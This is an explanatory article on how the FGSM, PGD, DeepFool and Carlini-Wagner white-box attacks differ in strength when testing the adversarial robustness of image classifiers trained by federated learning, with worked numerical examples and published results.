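# White-box attacks on federated-learned models: how FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner differ in strength

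## Federated learning, adversarial examples and robust accuracy

A white-box attack on a neural network uses the network's own weights to find a small change to an input that makes the network misclassify it. To test how well an image classifier resists such changes, researchers usually run one or more of four attacks: the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), projected gradient descent (PGD), DeepFool, and the Carlini-Wagner attack. They run the same attacks on models trained by federated learning, in which many devices or institutions train one model together without pooling their data. The four attacks differ considerably in strength, so a model that resists one may fail badly against another.

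### One round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, gave federated learning its name and its standard algorithm, federated averaging. They had phones in mind: people's photos and typed messages make good training data, but few people want to upload them. Each phone (or hospital, or bank) is a client, and a central server coordinates the clients in rounds. One round goes like this:

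1. The server picks some of the clients and sends them the current weights $w_t$ of the shared model, known as the global model.
2. Each chosen client $k$ trains that model on its own $n_k$ examples, often for several passes, and ends up with its own weights $w_{t+1}^k$.
3. The clients send their new weights back. The data stay where they are.
4. The server averages the weights in proportion to how much data each client holds:

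$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

Here $n$ is the total number of examples held by the clients whose models are averaged, so a client with 600 images counts twice as much as one with 300. The next round starts from $w_{t+1}$.

Federated averaging combines the clients' models by averaging their weights, and it relies on every client starting the round from the same global model. McMahan and colleagues tested the effect of a shared start by training two small networks on separate portions of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and averaging their weights. The averaged network had a lower loss on the full training set than either original if both had started from the same random weights, but it performed badly if they had started from different ones. On CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, federated averaging reached 85% test accuracy after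 2,000 rounds with 100 clients, compared with 86% for ordinary training on the pooled data.

### How experiments divide the data among clients

The clients' data in that CIFAR-10 run were independent and identically distributed (IID). The images had been divided among the clients at random, so each client held roughly the same mix. Real clients' data are usually non-IID, meaning that they differ from client to client. For example, one person photographs dogs and another photographs food, and neither collection resembles the population's.

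CIFAR-10 and MNIST are not divided among clients, so experimenters have to choose how to split them. McMahan and colleagues sorted MNIST by digit, cut it into 200 shards of 300 images and gave two shards to each of 100 clients, so most clients had only two digits. *Federated Learning with Non-IID Data* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2018) used ten clients and two splits that later work on robustness has reused. Each client holds images of a single class in the one-class split and of two classes in the two-class split. Both splits reduce clean accuracy, the share of unmodified test images that the model classifies correctly. On CIFAR-10 with small training batches, the one-class split lowered it by about 51 percentage points compared with training on pooled data, and the two-class split by about 16. With IID data the gap was under two points. Training on a client that has only images of ships shifts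 the weights towards predicting "ship", and averaging ten such one-sided updates is a poor substitute for training on all the data at once.

Most experiments today use a split between these extremes. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, drew each client's class mix at random from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates lists of proportions that add up to one. The concentration $\alpha$ sets how uneven the proportions are. Each client's mix approaches the overall one as $\alpha$ grows very large, and approaches a single class as $\alpha$ shrinks towards zero.

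Two papers can report the same $\alpha$ but have run rather different experiments, because they can divide the data in different ways. Hsu and colleagues drew a mix of classes for each client and gave every client 500 images. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of data in federated learning, describes a version that instead draws, for each class, the share that goes to each client. With five clients, one draw might send 15% of the images of a class to client 1, 52% to client 2, and only 3% to client 5. Clients then differ in how much data they hold as well as in what kind, and the amount affects their weight in the server's average.

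Published values of $\alpha$ range from 0.01 to 10,000. Nguyen and colleagues class values up to 0.1 as extremely non-IID and values of 100 or more as nearly IID. They also warn that using a fixed $\alpha$ tends to overstate accuracy and stability, because it mostly changes the label proportions and omits other problems in real deployments, such as clients dropping out. They prefer natural splits, as in FEMNIST, a handwriting dataset where each client is one writer.

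### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

An adversarial example is an input deliberately and slightly altered so that the model misclassifies it. "Slightly" needs a definition, because an attacker who can change the image without limit can always succeed. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask every paper on defences to state a threat model, which specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted actions. Most work on federated models assumes an attacker who wants any wrong answer (an untargeted attack), knows the model completely, and may change the image by at most a perturbation limit $\epsilon$.

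The size of a change depends on the norm. Write $\delta$ for the list of changes to all the pixel values of an image. Two norms matter here:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one value, and the L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change.

The most common limit on changes to CIFAR-10 images is 8/255 in the L-infinity norm. An image file stores the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and experimenters usually rescale them to run from 0 to 1. A limit of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker move each value up or down by at most eight of the original steps, about 3% of the range. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels and three colours, so the attacker may change all 3,072 values.

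*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust models, uses a limit of 8/255 for its L-infinity ranking and 0.5 for its L2 ranking. These limits are not interchangeable, so a robust accuracy figure is hard to interpret without its norm and limit. An attacker who shifts all 3,072 values in an image by the full 8/255 produces a change with an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 limit. The L2 limit, in turn, allows an attacker to change a single value by half its full range, which the L-infinity limit forbids.

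The 8/255 limit comes mostly from convention. Croce and colleagues use limits that the literature has settled on, chosen so that the true class of the image should stay the same. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that 8/255 is unrealistically strong on CIFAR-10, because even simple detectors catch nearly all the images altered by AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks run together, while other attacks succeed about as often and are much harder to detect. This is a fair point about deployed systems, where a detector can screen images before they reach the classifier, but it matters less for comparing two classifiers at the same limit. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm limits match real threats badly, but defend them by arguing that a model that fails inside such a limit will almost certainly fail against a more realistic attacker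 too.

### Why robust accuracy is an upper bound

In the strict sense, robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under every change within the limit. Croce and colleagues point out that calculating it exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which makes it infeasible at scale. So researchers run an attack and report the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly.

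Suppose a model classifies 850 of 1,000 clean test images correctly, and an attack finds adversarial examples for 300 of those. The model's clean accuracy is 85%, and its measured robust accuracy is 55%. Anyone can confirm the 300 failures by running the model on the altered images. Some of the other 550 images may also have adversarial examples that the attack missed because it took too few steps, used the wrong step size or followed misleading gradients. The true robust accuracy on these images is therefore at most 55%, and a stronger attack might lower the measured figure.

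If a model scores 60% under FGSM and 45% under PGD, at the same perturbation limit and on the same images, its true robust accuracy is at most 45%. Counting every image that either attack broke may lower that bound further, because FGSM may have broken a few images that PGD did not. Certified methods give a lower bound by proving that no adversarial example exists within the limit for a given image, but Croce and colleagues note that these bounds are often far below the true value.

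### Adversarial training, and where it enters the round

Ordinary training gives almost no protection. In *Delving into the Adversarial Robustness of Federated Learning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) report a federated CIFAR-10 model with 85.81% clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy was zero under 40-step PGD with a perturbation limit of 0.031 (about 8/255).

The main defence is adversarial training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as one problem inside another:

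$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

$L$ is the loss, which grows as the model gets the label $y$ more badly wrong, and $\theta$ stands for the weights. The inner maximum is the highest loss an attacker can cause with an allowed change to this image, given these weights. The trainer solves the outer minimum by finding weights that make this worst-case loss as small as possible. If training drove the loss close to zero for every allowed change, no attack within the limit could succeed.

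Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so trainers use an attack to approximate the solution. For each batch of images, the trainer runs PGD against the current weights, then takes an ordinary training step on the altered images. The loss that PGD finds is only a lower bound on the true maximum, which weakens the guarantee. A model may learn to resist the attack used in training but stay vulnerable to others, so Carlini and colleagues warn against testing it only with that attack.

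In the federated version, each client solves this problem on its own data, and the objective becomes

$$\min_w \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, F_k(w), \qquad F_k(w) = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i=1}^{n_k} \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon} L(w,\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i)$$

where the second sum runs over client $k$'s examples. All of the change falls in step 2 of the round. The server sends and averages weights exactly as before, and need not know that the clients are training on altered images. Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *FAT*, the first known study of the combination, had each client alter $K$ of the $N$ images in every batch and leave the rest clean, with $K/N$ set to one half in their basic experiments. On CIFAR-10 the clients used ten steps of PGD, each of size 2/255, inside a limit of 8/255. The price is computing time on the clients, who must calculate ten more gradients for each image they alter.

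In federated adversarial training, unlike central training, each client makes adversarial examples against its own copy of the model, which drifts away from the other clients' copies during local training. At test time, the attacker attacks the averaged model, which no client has trained against yet. Non-IID data push the copies further apart, so they probably reduce robustness as well as clean accuracy.

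### Who can get hold of the weights

White-box attacks need the model's architecture and weights. Carlini and colleagues defend the assumption that an attacker has both, although it can seem generous for a model that a company keeps on its own servers. They cite Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works.

White-box access is a realistic assumption in federated learning because the server itself gives clients the weights. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a survey of threats, describes the server sending the global model to all participants after aggregation, and lists end users of the finished service as possible adversaries with access to the final model. A client that keeps a copy can calculate exact gradients on its own machine, as often as needed and without the server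 noticing. It needs only the weights, an image and its label, not the other clients' data. The assumption is weaker when a few hospitals train a model and offer it to the public through a website, since outsiders never see the weights. Even then, any hospital that took part in the last rounds has something very close to the final model.

The federated learning literature uses "robustness" for resistance to both poisoning attacks and adversarial examples. In a poisoning attack, a malicious client interferes with training by corrupting its data (swapping labels, for instance) or sending the server doctored weights. FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner change only the inputs the model receives at test time. *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (Dang, Hapuarachchi et al., 2025) gives the example of an outsider who uses a messaging app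 and perturbs its inputs without interfering with training.

A federated model can face both malicious clients and adversarial examples. Zizzo and colleagues let 24 of 51 clients send doctored updates to a server that used trimmed mean, a rule that discards values far from the median. Clean accuracy on MNIST fell from 99% to 94%, while robust accuracy under PGD fell from 93% to at most 46%, so monitoring clean accuracy alone would have missed most of the damage.

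### Four attacks and two questions

FGSM calculates the gradient of the loss once and moves every pixel value by the maximum allowed amount in the direction that raises the loss. PGD takes many smaller steps of the same kind, usually from a random starting point, and brings the image back within the limit whenever a step exceeds it. DeepFool treats the boundary between classes as flat near the image, steps just across it, and repeats until the predicted class changes. Carlini-Wagner uses an optimiser to minimise a formula that penalises both the size of the change and a correct classification.

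FGSM and PGD are fixed-budget attacks. They look for an error within a given perturbation limit, so their results are naturally summarized as robust accuracy. DeepFool and the original Carlini-Wagner attack are minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. They yield a distance for each image, which papers often average over the test set.

With perfect attacks, one could convert between robust accuracy and distance to the nearest error. Let $r(x)$ be the distance from image $x$ to its nearest error, with $r(x)=0$ if the model already gets $x$ wrong. Then robust accuracy at limit $\epsilon$ is the share of test images with $r(x) > \epsilon$, and plotting that share against $\epsilon$ gives the whole robustness curve. An average distance loses much of this information, since a model that is very fragile on half its images and very robust on the other half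 can have the same average as one that is moderately robust on all of them. Real attacks can overestimate robustness on both measures. DeepFool may stop at an error when a nearer one exists, so its distances are upper bounds, and PGD's robust accuracy is also an upper bound.

The translation also works only within one norm. Researchers mostly run FGSM and PGD with an L-infinity limit and measure DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner in L2, so a table with one column for each attack may mix results measured in different norms.

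## How FGSM and PGD search within a fixed perturbation limit

FGSM and PGD keep a network's weights fixed and change the image to raise the loss, whereas training changes the weights to lower the loss on fixed images. Backpropagation, which computes the gradients for training, can also compute the gradient with respect to the pixel values, so ordinary training software can run either attack.

### FGSM takes one step to the edge of the limit

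Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived FGSM by pretending that the loss is a linear function of the image. Write $v = \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$ for the gradient of the loss at image $x$ with true label $y$. For a small change $\delta$, the first-order expansion is

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \sum_i v_i\,\delta_i$$

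The attacker can influence only the sum. Under an L-infinity limit, each $\delta_i$ may lie anywhere between $-\epsilon$ and $+\epsilon$ regardless of the others, so the attacker can maximise the sum one term at a time. If $v_i$ is positive, the best choice is $\delta_i = +\epsilon$. If $v_i$ is negative, it is $-\epsilon$. Either way the term adds $\epsilon|v_i|$ to the loss, which gives

$$\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(v), \qquad \text{predicted rise in loss} = \epsilon \sum_i |v_i|$$

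A pixel value with a tiny gradient moves as far as one with a large gradient because this norm limits each value's change separately. An L2 limit applies to all the changes combined, so the best step is proportional to $v$ itself.

The formula also shows how changes too small to notice can add up. If the entries of $v$ have an average size of $m$ and the image has $n$ values, the predicted rise is $\epsilon m n$, or about $96m$ for a CIFAR-10 image at a limit of 8/255. Random noise of the same size does much less damage because it changes values against the gradient about as often as with it.

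On MNIST, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and a limit of 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues raised the error rate of a simple linear classifier to 99.9% and that of a small neural network to 89.4%. This limit is about eight times the usual one for CIFAR-10, but MNIST digits stay readable because they are almost purely black and white.

### A linear example, where no attack does better

Take an "image" of two pixel values and a classifier with score $g(x) = w\cdot x + b$, where $w = (3, -4)$. The classifier predicts the true class as long as the score is positive, and for this image $g(x) = 1$. The loss falls as the score rises, so its gradient points along $-w$ and has the signs $(-,+)$. FGSM therefore lowers the first value by $\epsilon$ and raises the second by $\epsilon$:

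$$g(x+\delta) = 1 + 3(-\epsilon) - 4(+\epsilon) = 1 - 7\epsilon$$

The attack fails at $\epsilon = 0.10$, where the score is 0.3, and succeeds at $\epsilon = 0.15$, where the score is −0.05. The score crosses zero at $\epsilon = 1/7$, or about 0.143.

No other L-infinity attack can lower the score further, because the first pixel can lower it by at most $3\epsilon$ and the second by at most $4\epsilon$, and FGSM achieves both. Taking many smaller steps, as PGD does, would at best reach the same point. On this model, FGSM's failure at 0.10 therefore proves that no adversarial example exists within the limit. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that FGSM is likewise exact for logistic regression, which separates two classes with a linear score. Their logistic regression model for telling 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on clean digits and 99% under FGSM at 0.25.

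### A curved example, where one step jumps over the error

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are also close enough to linear for an attack that takes as little computation as FGSM to work on them. The attack's success rates support this only in part. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) measured how often a network switches between linear pieces along a line through the input, and found more switches in the FGSM direction than in a random one. A gradient measured at the clean image can therefore be a poor guide to the loss at the perturbation limit.

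Let $t$ be the fraction of the limit that an attack has used along its direction. Suppose that the margin, the true class's logit minus the highest other logit, is

$$\text{margin}(t) = 8(t-0.5)^2 - 0.5$$

The clean image has a margin of 1.5 and a slope of −8. A straight-line extension of that slope predicts a margin of −6.5 at the full limit, $t=1$, which would be a confident error. The real margin there is 1.5, so FGSM fails. The errors lie between $t=0.25$ and $t=0.75$, and FGSM's single step goes past that range.

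If the attack takes steps of 0.25 and measures the slope again after each one, the first step reaches $t=0.25$, where the margin is zero. The slope there is −4, so the attack continues in the same direction. The second step reaches $t=0.5$, where the margin is −0.5 and the model is wrong.

FGSM would have succeeded with half the limit, because it would have landed on $t=0.5$. So a model's robust accuracy under FGSM can rise as the limit grows, although its true robust accuracy cannot, since every change allowed under a small limit is also allowed under a larger one. A tester can find some of the errors FGSM misses by trying the same FGSM direction at several smaller sizes, which requires no new gradient.

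### PGD step by step

PGD turns the repeated small steps into a general procedure. In the version that Mądry and colleagues introduced, it runs as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the limit, by adding to each pixel value a random amount between $-\epsilon$ and $+\epsilon$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image and move every value by the step size $\alpha$ in the direction of the gradient's sign.
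3. Project the result back into the allowed region.
4. Repeat the step and the projection for a fixed number of steps, $K$.
5. Restart from other random points, if the tester can afford it, and count the image as broken if any run succeeds.

One step and its projection, written $\Pi$, are

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

Under an L-infinity limit, the projection clips each pixel value to the allowed range. If a pixel's original value is 100 on the 0–255 scale and the limit is 8, the attack must keep it between 92 and 108. A step of 2 from 107 would reach 109, so the projection lowers it to 108. The projection also keeps every value between 0 and 255, so the result is still an image.

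Mądry and colleagues use the sign at each step because every value then moves by $\alpha$, however small the gradient, which makes the step size easier to choose. Using the sign has a modest effect on the attack's strength. In *Rethinking PGD Attack* (2023), a robust network kept 43.2% accuracy under seven signed steps and 44.65% under seven steps along the raw gradient.

### The basic iterative method

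Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, had already repeated FGSM in small clipped steps, a method they called the basic iterative method (BIM). BIM starts from the clean image, while PGD starts from a random point near it. Kurakin and colleagues moved each pixel by 1 on the 0–255 scale per step, and set the number of steps to the smaller of $\epsilon+4$ and $1.25\epsilon$. At a limit of $\epsilon = 8$, that gives ten steps, two more than a pixel needs to reach the limit.

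On 50,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, FGSM halved the classifier's accuracy at a limit of only 2, but raising the limit to 32 barely lowered it further. BIM fooled the classifier more often than FGSM did at limits below 48. One would expect this pattern if FGSM often overshoots.

The names BIM and PGD are not used consistently. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines PGD as starting from either the clean image or a random point. The *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), a widely used software library, implements BIM as PGD with the random start switched off.

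A single random start makes little difference to PGD's strength. In *Rethinking PGD Attack*, seven-step PGD left the model with 43.2% accuracy when it started from a random point and 43.27% when it started from the clean image. *CalFAT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2022), a study of federated adversarial training, reports separate scores for BIM and PGD, both run with 20 steps and a limit of 8/255. The two scores never differ by more than 0.65 points across the seven training methods tested on CIFAR-10, so doing well against both attacks is little more evidence of robustness than doing well against one.

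### What sets PGD's strength

PGD can be weaker than FGSM if its steps are too short to reach the perturbation limit. In the linear example at $\epsilon = 0.15$, five steps of 0.02 from the clean image move each value by only 0.10. The score falls only to 0.3, so PGD fails, although FGSM succeeds.

In published experiments, PGD has been weaker than FGSM when its steps were too small. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, attacked a small network that detects intrusions from records of network traffic. They averaged its accuracy over limits from 0 to 0.30, so a lower average means a stronger attack. The average was 0.713 under FGSM. Under ten-step PGD, it was 0.761 with steps of 0.01 and 0.679 with steps of 0.05. Ten steps of 0.01 can move a value by at most 0.10, a third of the largest limit, so PGD could not reach the edge at the larger limits. A clipped value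 sits exactly on the edge, where FGSM would have put it, so the paper cannot be right to attribute PGD's weakness to projection at small limits. The paper's proposed step size, $\epsilon$ divided by the number of steps, lets PGD reach the edge only if it never changes direction.

Steps can also be too long. With a step equal to the full limit, PGD in the curved example alternates forever between $t=0$ and $t=1$, where the margin is 1.5. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) tried step sizes from $\epsilon$ down to $\epsilon/75$ and found that $\epsilon/10$ worked best on average under L-infinity limits. Croce and Hein tried three sizes, and $\epsilon/4$ (with some momentum carried over from earlier steps) most often gave the lowest accuracy. No single step size is best for every model. Mądry and colleagues used $\epsilon/4$ on their CIFAR-10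 model and reported that other settings did not lower accuracy significantly, but *WITCHcraft* (2019) strengthened a 40-step attack on that model by tuning only the step size. Croce and Hein developed APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size as it runs.

The first few attack steps lower accuracy the most. Mądry and colleagues measured 56.1% accuracy under FGSM on their CIFAR-10 model, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20. Further steps usually have less effect because the loss levels off. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), increasing the number of steps to 100 lowered a model's accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%. For this reason, Croce and Hein warn against judging an attack's strength by its number of steps.

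Restarting the attack from different points can lead to different local maxima of the loss. The same pre-trained model's accuracy fell to 52.9% when an outside evaluator ran 100 steps from 1,000 random starts. The evaluator used a subset of 1,000 test images, so chance may account for a point or two of the difference, but probably not all of it. Most of the benefit comes from the first few restarts. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) found that going from five restarts to 20 lowered accuracy by only about 0.2 points. Carlini and colleagues report that at least ten starting points have proved effective.

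Results on Mądry and colleagues' robust MNIST model, with a limit of 0.3, show how steps and restarts add up:

| Attack | Steps per run | Runs | Gradients per image | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 1 | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 800 | 90.4% |
| PGD | 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 89.3% |

Each PGD step here was 0.01, so 40 steps can move a pixel value by at most 0.4. A value that starts at one edge of the allowed range has to move 0.6 to reach the opposite edge, which may explain part of the gain from running 100 steps.

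**Loss function.** PGD can climb any loss that rises as the model gets closer to an error. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true class. With logits $z_j$ and true class $y$, the two most common losses are

$$L_{\text{CE}} = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j} \qquad\qquad L_{\text{margin}} = -z_y + \max_{j \ne y} z_j$$

The margin loss is the margin with its sign reversed, so it is positive exactly when the model is wrong. Cross-entropy has no such threshold, and its gradient can vanish when the model is extremely confident. Croce and Hein ran the same version of PGD with both losses on 43 models trained for L-infinity robustness. Average robust accuracy was 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.42% with the margin loss, so the margin loss gave the stronger attack on average. But cross-entropy was slightly stronger against Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10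 model, which kept 45.8% accuracy under 20 steps with cross-entropy and 46.8% under 30 steps with the margin loss.

The margin loss comes from Carlini and Wagner's work, and Mądry and colleagues label PGD with this loss "CW" in their results. PGD with this loss still has a fixed perturbation limit, unlike the original Carlini-Wagner attack, so a column headed "CW" can refer to either attack.

Some tests check only the last image of each run, and others check the image after every step. In the curved example, PGD with steps of 0.4 reaches an error at $t=0.4$, overshoots to $t=0.8$, and then alternates between the two. After 20 steps it has found the error ten times but ends on a correctly classified image. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* avoids missing such errors by counting an image as robust only if no step of any restart produced an error.

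### What the settings cost

Each gradient takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. FGSM needs one gradient per image, and $K$-step PGD needs up to $K$ per image in each run. On the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, FGSM takes 10,000 gradients and one run of 20-step PGD takes 200,000. The evaluation with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts allowed up to 100,000 gradients per image, which may be why it covered only 1,000 images. A tester can avoid much of this computation by dropping each image from later runs once an attack succeeds on it.

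Changing PGD's step size or loss function adds almost no compute to a single run, but searching for the best values requires many runs. Trying six step sizes with two losses takes twelve times as much compute. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) nevertheless recommends an exhaustive search over PGD's settings with many restarts, because testing a defence with the default settings can give misleading results.

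Adversarial training has to use less computation, and *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (2019) gives the usual number of PGD steps as 5 to 20. Restarts would add little in training because each image gets a new random start each time it is used.

### Why "PGD" alone does not name a test

To interpret a PGD score, a reader needs to know at least the norm, perturbation limit, step size, number of steps, starting point, number of restarts and loss function. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* lists two 20-step settings that were both common in the literature, one with steps of 0.007 from a random start and the other with steps of 0.003 from the clean image.

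Federated studies vary at least as much, and some leave settings out. Chen and colleagues state all the main ones, using 20 steps of 2/255 within a limit of 8/255. Chang, Laridi and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Federated Learning Against Adversarial Attacks for Speech Emotion Recognition*, ran five iterations within a limit of 0.05 but give no step size. Their undefended model's accuracy, averaged across the emotions, was 94.08% on clean recordings, 20.82% under FGSM and 9.96% under PGD. Five steps were enough for PGD to beat FGSM on that model, but these results don't show how far a longer attack would have lowered the accuracy of the defended models.

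*Improving Machine Learning Robustness via Adversarial Training* (Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2023) specifies seven steps of 2/255 for the PGD used in training, but gives neither the number of steps nor their size for the PGD used in testing. Carlini and colleagues ask testers to report every setting and how they chose it, because different settings can change an attack's success rate by orders of magnitude.

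### What a success or a failure reveals

A success is equally conclusive for both attacks, however crude the method that found it.

When FGSM fails on an image, it rules out only one of the perturbations the limit allows. That is enough to show that a linear model resists every perturbation within the limit on that image, but for a nonlinear model it is weak evidence of robustness, and weaker than a PGD failure. A network trained on FGSM examples can even learn to resist FGSM's single step while remaining vulnerable to PGD.

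When PGD fails, the tester knows that none of the gradient-ascent paths it tried reached an error. This is stronger evidence of robustness if accuracy stays the same when the tester adds steps and restarts and varies the step size and the loss. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find much higher losses than PGD does. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. Yet restarts lowered the accuracy of their MNIST model by almost three percentage points at 40 steps. The two findings are compatible because a slightly higher loss is enough to turn a barely correct classification into an error. All such evidence also assumes that the gradients are a useful guide to finding errors, which gradient masking can prevent.

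One PGD step of size $\epsilon$ from the clean image is FGSM, so a well-tuned PGD attack should reduce a model's accuracy at least as much as FGSM does at the same limit. If a paper reports higher accuracy under PGD than under FGSM, either the PGD settings were poor or the gradients were misleading over the longer search.

Neither FGSM nor PGD measures the distance to the nearest error. In the curved example, PGD stops at $t=0.5$, but the errors begin just beyond $t=0.25$. Robust accuracy at a single limit would be the same if the errors began at $t=0.9$.

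## How DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner search for the smallest perturbation

DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner are minimum-norm attacks, which set no limit on the perturbation and search for the smallest one that changes the model's prediction. The size of that perturbation gives a distance for each image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, estimate this distance with a geometric shortcut that needs a few dozen gradients on a ten-class problem. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, use a numerical optimisation that can need 200,000 gradients.

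### DeepFool's step on a linear model

Take a classifier with a linear score $g(x) = w\cdot x + b$ that predicts the true class while the score is positive. The images with a score of zero form a flat boundary, and a change $\delta$ moves the image onto it if $w\cdot\delta = -g(x)$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the size of $w\cdot\delta$ is at most $\|w\|_2\|\delta\|_2$. Every change that reaches the boundary therefore satisfies

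$$\|\delta\|_2 \ge \frac{|g(x)|}{\|w\|_2}$$

Only one change is that short, and it runs along $w$, at right angles to the boundary:

$$\delta = -\frac{g(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w$$

In the earlier linear example, $w = (3,-4)$ and the score is 1. The length of $w$ is 5, so the boundary is 0.20 away, and DeepFool's step is $-\tfrac{1}{25}(3,-4) = (-0.12,\ 0.16)$. The new score is $1 - 0.36 - 0.64 = 0$.

FGSM with a limit of 0.15 makes the change $(-0.15,\ 0.15)$ and succeeds. DeepFool's change includes a coordinate of 0.16, which exceeds that limit, so a tester who ran only DeepFool and counted changes within 0.15 would wrongly record this image as robust. DeepFool's change is the smallest successful one in L2, with a length of 0.20 compared with 0.21 for FGSM's. The smallest limit on each coordinate at which any attack can succeed is 1/7, and even at that limit FGSM's change has an L2 length of about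 0.202.

DeepFool also has an L-infinity version, which divides the score by the sum of the absolute weights and moves every input value by the same amount, up or down. In this example its step is $(-1/7,\ 1/7)$, the same change FGSM makes when it brings the score to zero.

### Repeating the step on a curved boundary

A neural network's score is not linear, so DeepFool replaces it with its tangent at the current image, steps to where the tangent reaches zero, and repeats:

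$$x^{t+1} = x^t - \frac{g(x^t)}{\|\nabla g(x^t)\|_2^2}\,\nabla g(x^t)$$

As Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues note, DeepFool is a form of Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero. The score and its slope determine the length of each step, so the tester doesn't need to choose a step size.

The earlier curved example had a margin of $8(t-0.5)^2 - 0.5$ along one line, with errors between $t=0.25$ and $t=0.75$. On that line DeepFool moves as follows:

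| Steps taken | Position $t$ | Margin | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.5 | −8 |
| 1 | 0.1875 | 0.281 | −5 |
| 2 | 0.2438 | 0.025 | −4.1 |
| 3 | 0.2499 | 0.0003 | −4.0 |

The curve flattens as it falls, so the tangent always reaches zero slightly too early, and DeepFool stays on the correct side of the boundary however many steps it takes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore multiply the total change by $1+\eta$ and set the overshoot $\eta$ to 0.02. After three steps, the enlarged change reaches $t = 0.255$, where the margin is about −0.02 and the model misclassifies the input. PGD, with steps of 0.25, stopped at $t=0.5$, almost twice as far.

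### Choosing among several classes

With ten classes, an image has a boundary with each of the nine others. For each other class $k$, DeepFool computes how far its logit trails that of the predicted class $p$, and how quickly the gap closes:

$$\text{estimated distance to class } k = \frac{|z_k - z_p|}{\|\nabla z_k - \nabla z_p\|_2}$$

DeepFool steps towards the class with the smallest estimated distance, then recomputes the estimates for all nine other classes. Suppose the model correctly labels an image "cat". The logit for "dog" trails by 1 and the gradient difference has length 4, so the estimated distance is 0.25. The logit for "frog" trails by 2, but its gradient difference has length 10, so the estimated distance is 0.20. DeepFool therefore moves towards "frog", although "dog" has the second-highest logit.

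Each DeepFool step computes the gradient of every logit, or ten gradients on CIFAR-10. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that DeepFool usually needed fewer than three steps, so attacking an image takes about as much computation as running PGD for 20 or 30 steps.

DeepFool tries to change the predicted class, whether or not the prediction was right. If the model already misclassifies an image, the attack may push it into the correct class, so the tester should record a distance of zero and skip the attack. The published algorithm also doesn't keep pixel values between 0 and 1, so the tester has to add a step that does.

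Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say that DeepFool is greedy and may miss the smallest perturbation that causes an error. If the boundary with "frog" curves away from the image and the one with "dog" curves towards it, DeepFool picks the wrong class from its initial estimates. The researchers still believed its perturbations were close to minimal, and their experiments seemed to support this. On a CIFAR-10 network with 11.5% test error, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 2.3% of the image's L2 norm. An older attack that solves a series of optimisation problems averaged 2.4% and took more than 50 seconds per image, compared with 1.1 seconds for DeepFool.

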